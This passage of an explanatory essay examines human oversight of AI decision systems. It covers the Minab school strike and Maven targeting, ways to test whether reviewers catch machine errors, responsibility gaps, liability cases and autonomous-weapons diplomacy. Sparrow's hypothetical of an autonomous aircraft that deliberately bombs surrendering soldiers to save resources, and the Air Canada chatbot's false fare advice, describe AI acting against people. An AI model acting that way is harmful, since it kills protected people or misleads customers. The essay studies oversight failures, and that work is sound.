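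The role of AI is less certain. American forces planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence and can suggest targets. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that software could even have prevented the attack by comparing old and new images or searching the internet.

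Later reports gave Maven a larger role. According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg report, sources said that Maven had recommended the school as a target and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Some of these staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report based on American coverage. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence.

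The March and autumn accounts can both be true. Some people may have let the record go out of date, and others may have relied on software to detect that it was outdated. If Palantir has described its role accurately, those who relied on the software were counting on a check that nobody had promised to carry out.

A person probably approved the strike; David Petraeus, a retired American general, gave that as his own assessment in October. But human approval would have offered little protection if the reviewer had only the outdated record the machine used. Albergotti's military sources said that people normally review each target in the last day or two before a strike and ask for a detailed image comparison if something seems odd. A reviewer with only the old information would have had little reason to ask for one. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists, whose team had lost staff,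 never assessed the site.

None of this is final. Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By 23 October the Pentagon had neither published them nor announced a release date, according to EconoTimes.

### Designing a review that finds errors

Green called it an open question how far better design could improve oversight, but the evidence suggests that reviewers first need some information that does not come from the machine. The hotline staff in Allegheny County could consult records that the faulty calculation had not affected, whereas the people who reviewed the Minab target apparently worked from the same mistaken entry as the software. Such information might be a doctor's letter or a phone call to the claimant for a disability claim, or a recent photograph for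 an air strike.

A reviewer also needs enough time to examine the evidence. A bank clerk with ninety seconds for each refusal can read a score but not examine a tax return. A limit of 40 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day would give her about eleven minutes for each. The bank would then need to hire more clerks or send them fewer files.

Reviewers may do better when they receive fewer files. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested software that advised people only when its advice was likely to help them. These people made more accurate predictions than people who received advice every time, and paid more attention to the advice they got. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task, though they could not show that dividing the work caused the improvement. A benefits agency might have software add up the points and caseworkers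 look only for circumstances the form leaves out.

Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm better when they had to make a provisional decision before seeing its answer. This takes longer, but it gives caseworkers their own judgment to compare with the algorithm's answer.

Even a caseworker who spots an error may let it stand if disagreeing is awkward. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their responsibility. Many agencies make this worse by requiring written reasons or a supervisor's approval only when someone overrides the software. An agency could instead ask for brief reasons for a random sample of all decisions, so that agreeing takes as much effort as disagreeing.

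An agency can test whether its reviewers catch a machine's errors. Airports test their screeners by adding images of fictional weapons to baggage scans. A benefits agency could mix invented claims with known errors into the real ones, then remove them before sending any letters. If caseworkers caught 12 of 40, the estimated catch rate would be 30%, but with so few files the true rate could easily be anywhere from 18% to 45%. The agency would also need several hundred files that experts had confirmed as correct, to see how many the caseworkers overturned.

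Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble real ones. A caseworker who notices that a claimant is listed as 140 years old may still miss a mistake about a claimant whose condition varies from day to day.

Measuring how often reviewers override the software takes less work, but the rate is easy to misread. Very frequent agreement, which European guidance treats as a sign that nobody is really deciding, can also mean that the software is usually right. In the earlier example, only 2% of its decisions are wrong, so a regulator that required caseworkers to overturn 10% would make them change 1,000 decisions, at least 800 of which had been correct. Override rates are more useful for comparisons. A rate that falls every afternoon, or drops by half when the workload doubles, suggests that reviewers have stopped reading the cases.

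Green would make such evidence a condition of using the software. Under his proposal, an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show that the planned oversight works. It could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the explanation and a democratic process had approved it. If tests showed that the oversight did not work, the agency would have to improve the software or do without it. This is more demanding than Article 14 of the AI Act, which calls for overseers who are aware of automation bias but sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch.

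An army could run similar tests in exercises, for instance by leaving a school on an old list of military sites and seeing whether anyone removes it. But it would have good reasons to keep the results secret, so outsiders would find it much harder to judge how well its reviewers catch errors.

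## Accountability gaps and ways to close them

Even a well-designed review misses some errors, and the people harmed want someone to answer for them. An accountability gap arises when a machine causes wrongful harm and nobody can fairly or lawfully be held responsible. Some philosophers think machines that learn make such gaps unavoidable. Lawyers have tried to close them by finding a guilty person, making a state or company pay, or treating the machine as a legal person.

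### The argument that nobody is responsible

In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, described how people usually divide responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer specifies what it will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly takes responsibility for the consequences. If someone's candle burns the house down, the owner is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias argued that learning machines upset this arrangement:

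1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules it follows, so its makers cannot foresee or control everything it does.
3. The operator cannot predict these changes either, and often cannot supervise the machine in real time.
4. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody is responsible.

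One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer replies that the lift has changed its own settings since the sale. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so engineers cannot remove them all without stopping it from learning.

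*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied a similar argument to war and added a moral premise, that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow imagined an intelligent aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and they could not predict what it would learn. The commander took a risk in launching it, as an officer does when firing artillery, but Sparrow thought blaming her would become less fair as the aircraft came closer to choosing its own targets. No one could punish the aircraft either, since punishment requires the capacity to suffer.

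Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control fully but are too young to be blamed. He concluded that using the weapons would be unfair to the victims if nobody took responsibility, and to the commanding officer if she had to take it.

The argument is weaker for present machines than for Sparrow's aircraft. A commander who cannot control what a weapon does after launch can still decide whether to launch it. Sparrow thought that the autonomous weapons of 2007 resembled other long-range weapons that may go astray. Matthias conceded in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that a properly trained commander can be to blame for knowingly using an unpredictable weapon that kills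 civilians.

The argument is stronger where the decision to use the machine was reasonable, such as when the tests went well and the commander set careful limits, but the weapon still killed the wrong people. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reply that bridges also sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault. In their view, society can accept this if engineers have reduced the risk as far as technologically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers and courts have settled what reasonable care requires for bridges, but nobody has yet done so for AI. They also warn that if engineers decide how much risk is acceptable, they may honestly conclude that nobody was to blame when the public would disagree.

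### The Tempe crash and the moral crumple zone

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The car, travelling at 45 miles an hour, was then about 113 metres away, more than twice the distance it would normally need to stop.

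Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. They had also designed the system not to brake once a collision was imminent, leaving that to the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. She was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap, and the crash helps to show how they differ:

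- In a culpability gap, everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Tempe was not a clear example, because Vasquez had looked away and Uber had supervised its drivers poorly.
- In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain to one another what happened. Vasquez, for example, could hardly have explained why the software failed to recognise a pedestrian.
- In a public accountability gap, officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens. Arizona allowed the tests with oversight that the NTSB judged insufficient.
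- In an active responsibility gap, people do not recognise or fulfil their duty to prevent harm in the first place. The NTSB blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture for its failure to assess risks properly or deal with inattentive drivers.

A single remedy is unlikely to close all four gaps. Convicting a driver does not make the software easier to understand, and perfectly explainable software would not have made Uber's managers supervise their drivers.

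Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, even though the operator may have had little control over what happened.

Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured its speed, the autopilot disconnected and the crew responded wrongly. Two of the three pilots had most of their experience in highly automated Airbuses, and pilots lose skill when automation does most of the flying. News reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

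Prosecutors charged only the operator, Vasquez, over the Tempe crash. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Billeaud, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023). Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family (Arizona State Law Journal, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failures as contributing factors. Its chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe*, 2019).

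Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because she had working brakes and her job was to watch the road. But people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs them, and Uber had made her the last safeguard. Her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out without a second employee. It was fair to blame her for looking away, but her conviction did not address the decisions that had made safety depend so heavily on one person's attention.

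Operators are not always blamed when a machine fails. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the patients sued its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that investigators had already traced it to the machine's software when the story became public. But Green warned that laws requiring human oversight can expose an official to blame by making her sign a program's decisions.

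### Who answers for a bus hit by mistake

Suppose a commander launches an autonomous munition to search a road for tanks. It misidentifies a bus as a tank and kills 20 civilians. Her legal position depends largely on what she knew and intended.

| Legal route | She meant to hit the bus | She knew of a serious risk to civilians | She had no reason to expect civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crime at the International Criminal Court (ICC) | Guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
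| War crime in a court that accepts recklessness | Guilty | Possibly guilty | Not guilty |
| Command responsibility for the munition's act | Unnecessary, as she is guilty herself | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
| State responsibility | State owes reparation | State owes reparation if its precautions fell short | State probably owes nothing |
| War torts, a proposed remedy | State pays | State pays | State pays in the broader version |

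#### Intent and recklessness

The ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, generally requires both intent and knowledge. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander intentionally directed an attack at civilians. Foreseeing a risk and accepting it is not enough, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), which cites the court's judgment against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga. If she knew that the munition mistook one bus in ten for a tank and launched it over a busy road, she behaved terribly but probably did not commit this crime.

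Other courts can apply a lower standard. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted this to include recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that the protocol also requires death or serious injury, which prosecutors could easily prove here.

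Prosecutors might still struggle to prove what the commander had been thinking. Legal scholar Marta Bo found that even a lower standard of intent would often not be met when people work with autonomous targeting systems, according to the Asser Institute's *New publication Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*. These systems change what their users perceive and understand. For example, an operator who sees only a tank symbol on her screen may never consciously consider that the target could be a bus.

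If the operator sees that the munition is heading for a bus, has time to stop it and does nothing, she may be no easier to convict, because criminal law often treats failing to act differently from acting. Opinio Juris notes that courts can apparently convict someone of a crime by omission only if the crime requires a particular result. The ICC's offence of attacking civilians consists of directing an attack, whether or not anyone dies. The equivalent offence under the protocol requires death or injury, so it may be a better basis for prosecuting her.

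Soldiers who make honest mistakes with ordinary weapons also usually avoid conviction, so accountability gaps existed before autonomous weapons. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) disputes the idea that mistakes in war must leave such gaps. States could narrow them by making it a crime to launch a weapon recklessly, just as many already punish reckless driving. A commander who took proper care would still not be convicted, nor should she be, because she would have done nothing to deserve punishment.

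#### Command responsibility

Command responsibility looks promising because it does not require the commander to have intended the crime. Prosecutors must prove that she had effective control over subordinates who committed a crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. If her lieutenant deliberately set the munition to attack buses and she ignored the warning signs, she could be guilty.

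The doctrine of command responsibility does not work well when the only subordinate is a munition. Rethinking SLIC points out that a war crime requires a guilty mind, which a munition lacks, so there may be no underlying crime for which the commander could be responsible. Human Rights Watch adds that an operator may be unable to foresee an unlawful attack in time to prevent it, and cannot punish the machine afterwards. Extending the doctrine to machines would make the commander guilty of failing to prevent a crime that nobody had committed. A separate offence of using such weapons carelessly would describe the commander's conduct more accurately.

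Others would assign responsibility further up the chain of command. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* argues that the military hierarchy already provides a way to share responsibility for what such weapons do. Hughes's *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control* (2020) identifies four layers of control: the politicians who decide on war, the officials who review and buy the weapon, the developers who program it and the people who use it. Hughes thinks existing international law is mostly sufficient, though he proposes a modest addition for weapons reviewers. In the bus case, an official who had hidden test results about buses might be far more culpable than the commander. But if each person made a small mistake, dividing responsibility among them might leave nobody guilty of a crime.

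Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This could work for political responsibility. For example, a minister might promise to resign after an unlawful strike and to explain the strike to the victims' families. But accepting responsibility in advance would be a poor basis for a prison sentence, since volunteering to take the blame does not make anyone culpable.

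#### State responsibility

An injured country can bring a claim against a state even if no individual is guilty, but it must prove that the conduct was attributable to the state and breached an international obligation. Attribution is easy to prove if soldiers launched the munition, because armies are organs of the state. A breach is harder to prove, because the law of war does not forbid every attack that kills civilians. If the soldiers took all feasible precautions and reasonably believed they were attacking a tank, the state may have broken no rule and owe nothing.

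Even a strong claim may not reach a court. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, so the passengers' families would need a willing government to sue for them. State immunity usually prevents them from suing a government in another country's courts. In 2012, the ICJ held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi war crimes sue it in Italian courts.

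The families might sue the manufacturer instead, but Human Rights Watch notes that US law protects military contractors in two ways. A contractor is generally immune from liability for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew about but the government did not. Under a separate exception for combat activities, contractors owe no duty of reasonable care to people the military uses force against.

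#### War torts

In 2016 the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts" for cases where an autonomous weapon seriously violates the law of war but nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a civil wrong for which the law provides compensation. Under her proposal, the state that used the weapon would have to pay, and the families would not have to prove anyone was at fault. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks and from any kind of weapon. The extended version would cover the bus passengers even if the commander had been careful.

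The broader version would close most of the compensation gap. Claimants would mainly have to prove that an act of war harmed them and identify the state that carried it out. Identifying the state could still be difficult after an attack by an unmarked drone. The larger problem is political, because states have not created such a system, and those that expect to fight often have the most to lose from one. A state might also treat compensation as the price of a strike, so payment would have to supplement criminal law.

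### Civilian claims about chatbots, cars and robots

Civil courts can usually find a company to sue. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. According to another page on the airline's website, passengers could not claim the fare after travelling. Air Canada refused to refund the difference and suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

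In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this argument and awarded C$650.88 in damages. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly gave false information, and that reasonable reliance on this information caused a loss. A passenger would probably fail to show reasonable reliance on an implausible promise, such as free flights for life. In *Pintarich*, by contrast, the Australian tax office was not bound by a letter its own system generated. The *Moffatt* tribunal did not decide how accurate a chatbot must be, and its decision does not bind other courts.

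A jury divided the blame between Tesla and the driver in the *Benavides* case. In 2019, a driver in Florida using Tesla's Autopilot bent down to find his phone, with his foot on the accelerator. The car drove through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs had to convince the jury that a product defect or inadequate warnings had contributed to the crash, even though the driver was plainly careless.

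In August 2025, the jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay a further $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The jury divided fault for one crash between a driver and a manufacturer, which the single conviction in Tempe could not do.

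California has partly enacted Etzioni's rule, at least for civil cases. Since January 2026, its statute AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But claimants must still prove their case, and defendants can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Matthias's problem can therefore still arise under ordinary negligence law.

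The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

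In another of Matthias's examples, a robot pet discovers that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child. Matthias asked whether anyone could justly be responsible for behaviour that the robot had learned in the family's home. Under the directive, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer that designs a robot capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, but it can plead that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law excludes this defence.

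The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. The executive stuck on the 34th floor and the decorator whom a bank's software wrongly refused a loan would therefore get nothing under it. They would have to rely on other laws and would often have to prove fault.

A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped with such claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. If the decorator suspected discrimination, for example, the disclosure rules might have given him access to the bank's test results. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claimants who have to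 prove fault must therefore rely mostly on national rules of evidence.

### Compensation without blame

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that deciding who pays does not settle who did wrong. A rich company may prefer paying claims to changing its behaviour. Suppose a fault in a delivery robot injures ten people a year and each receives €500,000. If preventing the injuries would cost €20 million a year, the company saves €15 million a year by paying the €5 million in claims instead. Liability also doesn't address dangerous decisions that happen not to hurt anyone.

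This is a good reason not to rely on compensation alone, but not a reason to reject compensation without proof of fault. An injured child needs treatment whether or not an engineer was careless. Requiring her parents to identify a careless engineer would often leave them with neither money nor anyone to blame. Civil courts can also express blame when the evidence justifies it, as the punitive damages against Tesla show.

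However, compensation can make it easier to avoid explaining what happened. The Australian government's second Robodebt settlement paid victims without a court deciding whether officials had knowingly broken the law. Sparrow thought bereaved relatives were entitled to know who was responsible and why. In Tempe, the NTSB's investigation, rather than Uber's settlement, publicly explained how the company's decisions had contributed to Herzberg's death. An independent investigation can do this even when nobody deserves punishment, so states could require one as well as compensation after serious harm.

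### Making the machine a legal person

In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. The idea has a precedent in companies, which are legal persons although they have no minds. Victims could sue a robot with its own bank account or insurance policy without having to find out whether the programmer, owner or data supplier had made the decisive mistake.

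A robot with legal personhood can compensate people only if it has money. If a delivery robot holds €20,000 and causes €500,000 of injuries, its victim is €480,000 short unless the law also makes the owner or an insurer pay. An owner who isn't liable could keep the profits the robot had earned and would have less reason to maintain it properly. Compulsory insurance can guarantee payment without making the robot a legal person, as it already does for cars in many countries.

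The comparison with companies is also misleading, because companies have directors who can change how they behave and whom a court can sometimes punish. Making a robot solely responsible for its own actions could protect those directors from the consequences of their decisions. Air Canada tried to use its chatbot in much the same way. Legislators could prevent this by keeping the owner and manufacturer liable too, but then the robot's legal status would add little for the victim.

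Personhood would not settle who deserves blame either, because a court could not punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow argued that if a machine could suffer, it would have moral claims of its own, so an army that sent it to war to spare human soldiers would still be risking a soldier's life.

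## Speed, scale and military competition as limits on human control

A duty to control a machine has little effect if nobody can carry it out. Critics make three different arguments that human control is impracticable: machines act too fast for people, they make too many decisions for people to review, and a state that insists on control will lose to an enemy that does not. Hiring more reviewers might clear a backlog of benefit claims, but it would not help a ship's crew under missile attack or persuade a hostile government to restrain itself.

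### Twenty seconds to stop a missile

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 6 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. The missile will hit the ship in 20 seconds. If the crew must destroy it at least a kilometre away to avoid the debris, they have 16.7 seconds to do so. An interceptor flying at 600 metres a second takes 1.7 seconds to travel that kilometre, so they must launch it within 15 seconds of detection. If the ship's computer needs the first five seconds to establish a track, the crew has ten seconds to decide whether to fire.

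An officer might manage to approve one interception in ten seconds, but probably not four at once. If the missile were three times as fast, it would be too late to launch an interceptor by the time the computer had established the track.

Navies therefore make the decision earlier. The American Phalanx gun, which many warships carry as a last defence, can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. On ships with the larger Aegis system, officers can specify in advance which kinds of object the system may fire at automatically. In the example, the captain could limit automatic fire to objects that are heading for the ship at more than 250 metres a second and less than 50 metres above the sea, which would exclude any airliner at cruising height. Patriot crews killed three allied airmen in 2003, so she would still have to find out whether friendly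 jets might fly low and fast near the ship. She should also switch automatic fire off once the threat has passed.

Nobody can approve every interception, but a person can still judge when to activate the system and within what limits. This is a form of the indirect control that the Geneva expert group accepted in its September report.

Lack of time is a weaker reason to remove human approval from attacks than from missile defense. A defender has to act before an incoming missile hits, whereas an attacker can usually choose when to strike. A crew hunting a parked radar can wait ten minutes for a second image. A mobile rocket launcher may drive away a few minutes after firing, but an operator with a working video link still has time to look at it. Competition between armies can make speed matter more. If the enemy has automated its own attacks, an army that takes a minute to approve each shot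 may lose.

### Jamming and the last stretch of a drone's flight

In Ukraine, jamming has been a major reason for giving drones more autonomy. Near the target, enemy jammers can drown out the operator's radio link, and hills or buildings may block it as the drone descends. A drone flying at 25 metres a second that loses its link 500 metres from a tank has to rely on tracking software for the last 20 seconds.

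In Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025, Ukraine sent 117 drones with this kind of guidance against airbases deep inside Russia. According to *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*, an article from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, people chose the targets, but a drone that had locked on to one could keep tracking and strike it even if the Russians cut the link. If that happened, the operators could no longer call off the attack.

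A drone that searches an area and chooses its own target takes more control away from the operator. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, told The Guardian that "we strive for full autonomy", but there is little public evidence that armies use such drones routinely. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, cited activists who said that armies had deployed drones able to strike independently in some instances, but not widely. Even this limited use is hard to confirm, because a video of a drone hitting a truck does not show who or what selected the truck.

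An army can counter jamming without autonomous guidance. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, which carries the video and the operator's commands and cannot be jammed. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but the operator can turn the drone away from a bus until the last moment. An army that chooses tracking software instead has decided that range or convenience is worth some loss of control.

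### A million decisions a year

A public agency that makes a million decisions a year and wants a person to spend ten minutes on each needs about 166,700 hours of review. If a full-time reviewer works 1,600 hours a year, the agency needs about 104 reviewers. At €60,000 each, they would cost €6.25 million a year, or €6.25 per decision.

The cost of human review might be too much for a parking permit, but it is small for a disability benefit worth thousands of euros a year. People cannot review every decision that some systems make. A company that filters a billion emails a day would need more than 600,000 full-time reviewers to spend ten seconds on each. But few laws require a person to judge whether an email is spam. Laws that require human review mostly cover decisions such as those on loans and benefits, and agencies and firms that say they have too many of these to review are usually objecting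 to the cost.

In the Robodebt scheme, that cost would have been small next to the cost of the mistake. By Christmas 2016, the Australian government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. About 108 officials could have spent ten minutes reviewing each one, while the scheme eventually cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. But extra staff would have helped only if they could question the averaging method, and ten minutes is not enough to obtain someone's old payslips.

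An agency can also review fewer files. Suppose its software refuses 200,000 of the million claims, 12,000 of them wrongly, and wrongly approves 8,000 others. Suppose also that 10% of all refused claimants ask for a review, compared with 30% of those wrongly refused.

| What people review | Files a year | Full-time reviewers | Wrong decisions in those files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 1,000,000 | 104 | 20,000 |
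| Every refusal | 200,000 | 21 | 12,000 |
| Refusals, on request | 20,000 | 2 | 3,600 |
| A random 1% of decisions | 10,000 | 1 | About 200 |

The last column shows how many errors the reviewers have a chance to find, though they would miss some. Review on request uses their time best, because 18% of the files they read contain an error, compared with 2% of all files. But 8,400 people whom the software wrongly refused never ask for a review. Some may be too ill to write a letter or may not know that they can. Reviewing every refusal would cover these people without a request, but it takes ten times as many staff. It still misses the wrongful approvals, which can hurt claimants too if the agency later demands the money back.

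Reviewing a random sample of files helps very few individuals, but it is the cheapest way to find faults in the system itself. By checking 10,000 files, the agency could estimate the error rate at between about 1.7% and 2.3%, assuming the reviewers judged the files correctly. The reviewers might also notice that many of the errors concern people who often fall. Requests for review are a poor substitute because the people who complain are not typical of everyone the software assessed. The agency could review every refusal and a random 1% of approvals with only 22 staff.

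An army is freer than a benefits agency to make fewer decisions. Suppose its software proposes 500 targets a day and a proper check takes two hours. Checking them all would take 125 analysts working eight-hour days. An army with 25 analysts can check 100 targets, and the law of war does not oblige it to attack the other 400. Commanders may want to attack them anyway, especially if they think the enemy will act first.

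### Losing to an enemy with fewer scruples

The competition argument starts from the claim that human control can put a military at a disadvantage. In a hypothetical war, two countries each launch 1,000 drones. Jamming stops 60% of the first country's drones, which need an operator to confirm the target, but only 20% of the second country's, which choose their own targets. The second country gets 800 drones through, and the first gets 400. The second country's drones may also hit more civilians, but a government that fears defeat may accept that.

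Whether such rivals can agree on limits depends on what each wants. If both would hold back as long as they were confident the other was doing the same, their main problem is trust, and inspections could help. If each would gain by cheating even while the other complied, inspections would have to come with a penalty large enough to cancel the gain. A government that expects to win the race may not want mutual limits at all.

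The United States now seems closest to this last position. In its 2025 National Security Strategy, it vows to dominate autonomous weapons, according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth called for "eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI and for using AI agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

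China's position is less clear. Hiebert writes that Beijing has sometimes supported some kind of ban. But researchers at Georgetown University who analysed thousands of procurement requests found that the Chinese military was developing prototypes of AI that can identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space.

These plans do not show what either country can already do. The Pentagon expected its Replicator programme to put thousands of uncrewed systems into service by August 2025, but Project Ploughshares cites reports that it had received only hundreds. Each side may therefore be racing against what it fears the other will build. Suppliers also compete. Luke Barnes, a research scientist at New York University, warned during the Anthropic dispute that rewarding the first company willing to cross an ethical line "starts a race to the bottom".

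### Limits that outsiders can check

Even governments that want mutual limits need a way to detect cheating. Inspectors can count missile silos on satellite images, but they cannot see whether a drone's software waits for an operator to confirm a target. A software update could remove that step without changing the drone's appearance. An army could show inspectors one version of the code and load another after they left. Most armies would refuse to show their code at all, because an enemy who knew how the software recognised a tank could work out how to fool it.

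Limits on the type of target, the area and the duration of an attack are easier to check because they can leave physical evidence. A seeker that detects only radar signals cannot home in on a person, and an expert can often identify the seeker from wreckage. Fuel or battery capacity limits flight time. Wreckage 40 kilometres outside the area a government says it attacked suggests that the government broke the limit on area, unless the weapon malfunctioned.

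But this works much better for a radar-hunting munition than for a drone with a camera, which could recognise tanks today and people after an update. A drone that can fly for six hours may also have had orders to stop after two. Much of the evidence appears only after somebody has used the weapon. A treaty could require armies to record operators' commands and give investigators the records. A government with something to hide might refuse, but it would then have to explain why it had none to show.

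A treaty can influence armies even without strict inspections. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines relies mainly on its members' own reports. The United States never joined, yet it restricted its own use of these mines for years before supplying some to Ukraine in 2024. Recent withdrawals from the ban also support the competition argument. In 2025 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began to leave, citing the threat from Russia. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty, so they had more reason than most members to fear an army not bound by it.

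Armies also have their own reasons to limit autonomous weapons. A commander does not want a drone that might attack her own trucks or cross a border and start another war. Reliability testing and limits on where and how long a weapon operates therefore often serve both military interests and the law. Those interests diverge from the law over civilians. A drone that attacked everyone carrying a rifle in a village would be predictable, but some of those people might be farmers or guards.

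### The Geneva Review Conference

Governments had a chance to agree on binding limits in November 2026, when the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met for their Seventh Review Conference. They had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a treaty by 2026.

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol, which is a binding addition to the convention. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee dealing with the matter, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, expected fierce opposition from the United States and Russia. Magnus Løvold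 works for Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the eventual outcome.

On 29 October, 163 countries voted in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine countries abstained. But an "instrument" can be voluntary, so the vote overstated support for binding rules. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published a lower figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist described these 98 states as supporting or open to negotiating such an instrument, so some had not firmly committed.

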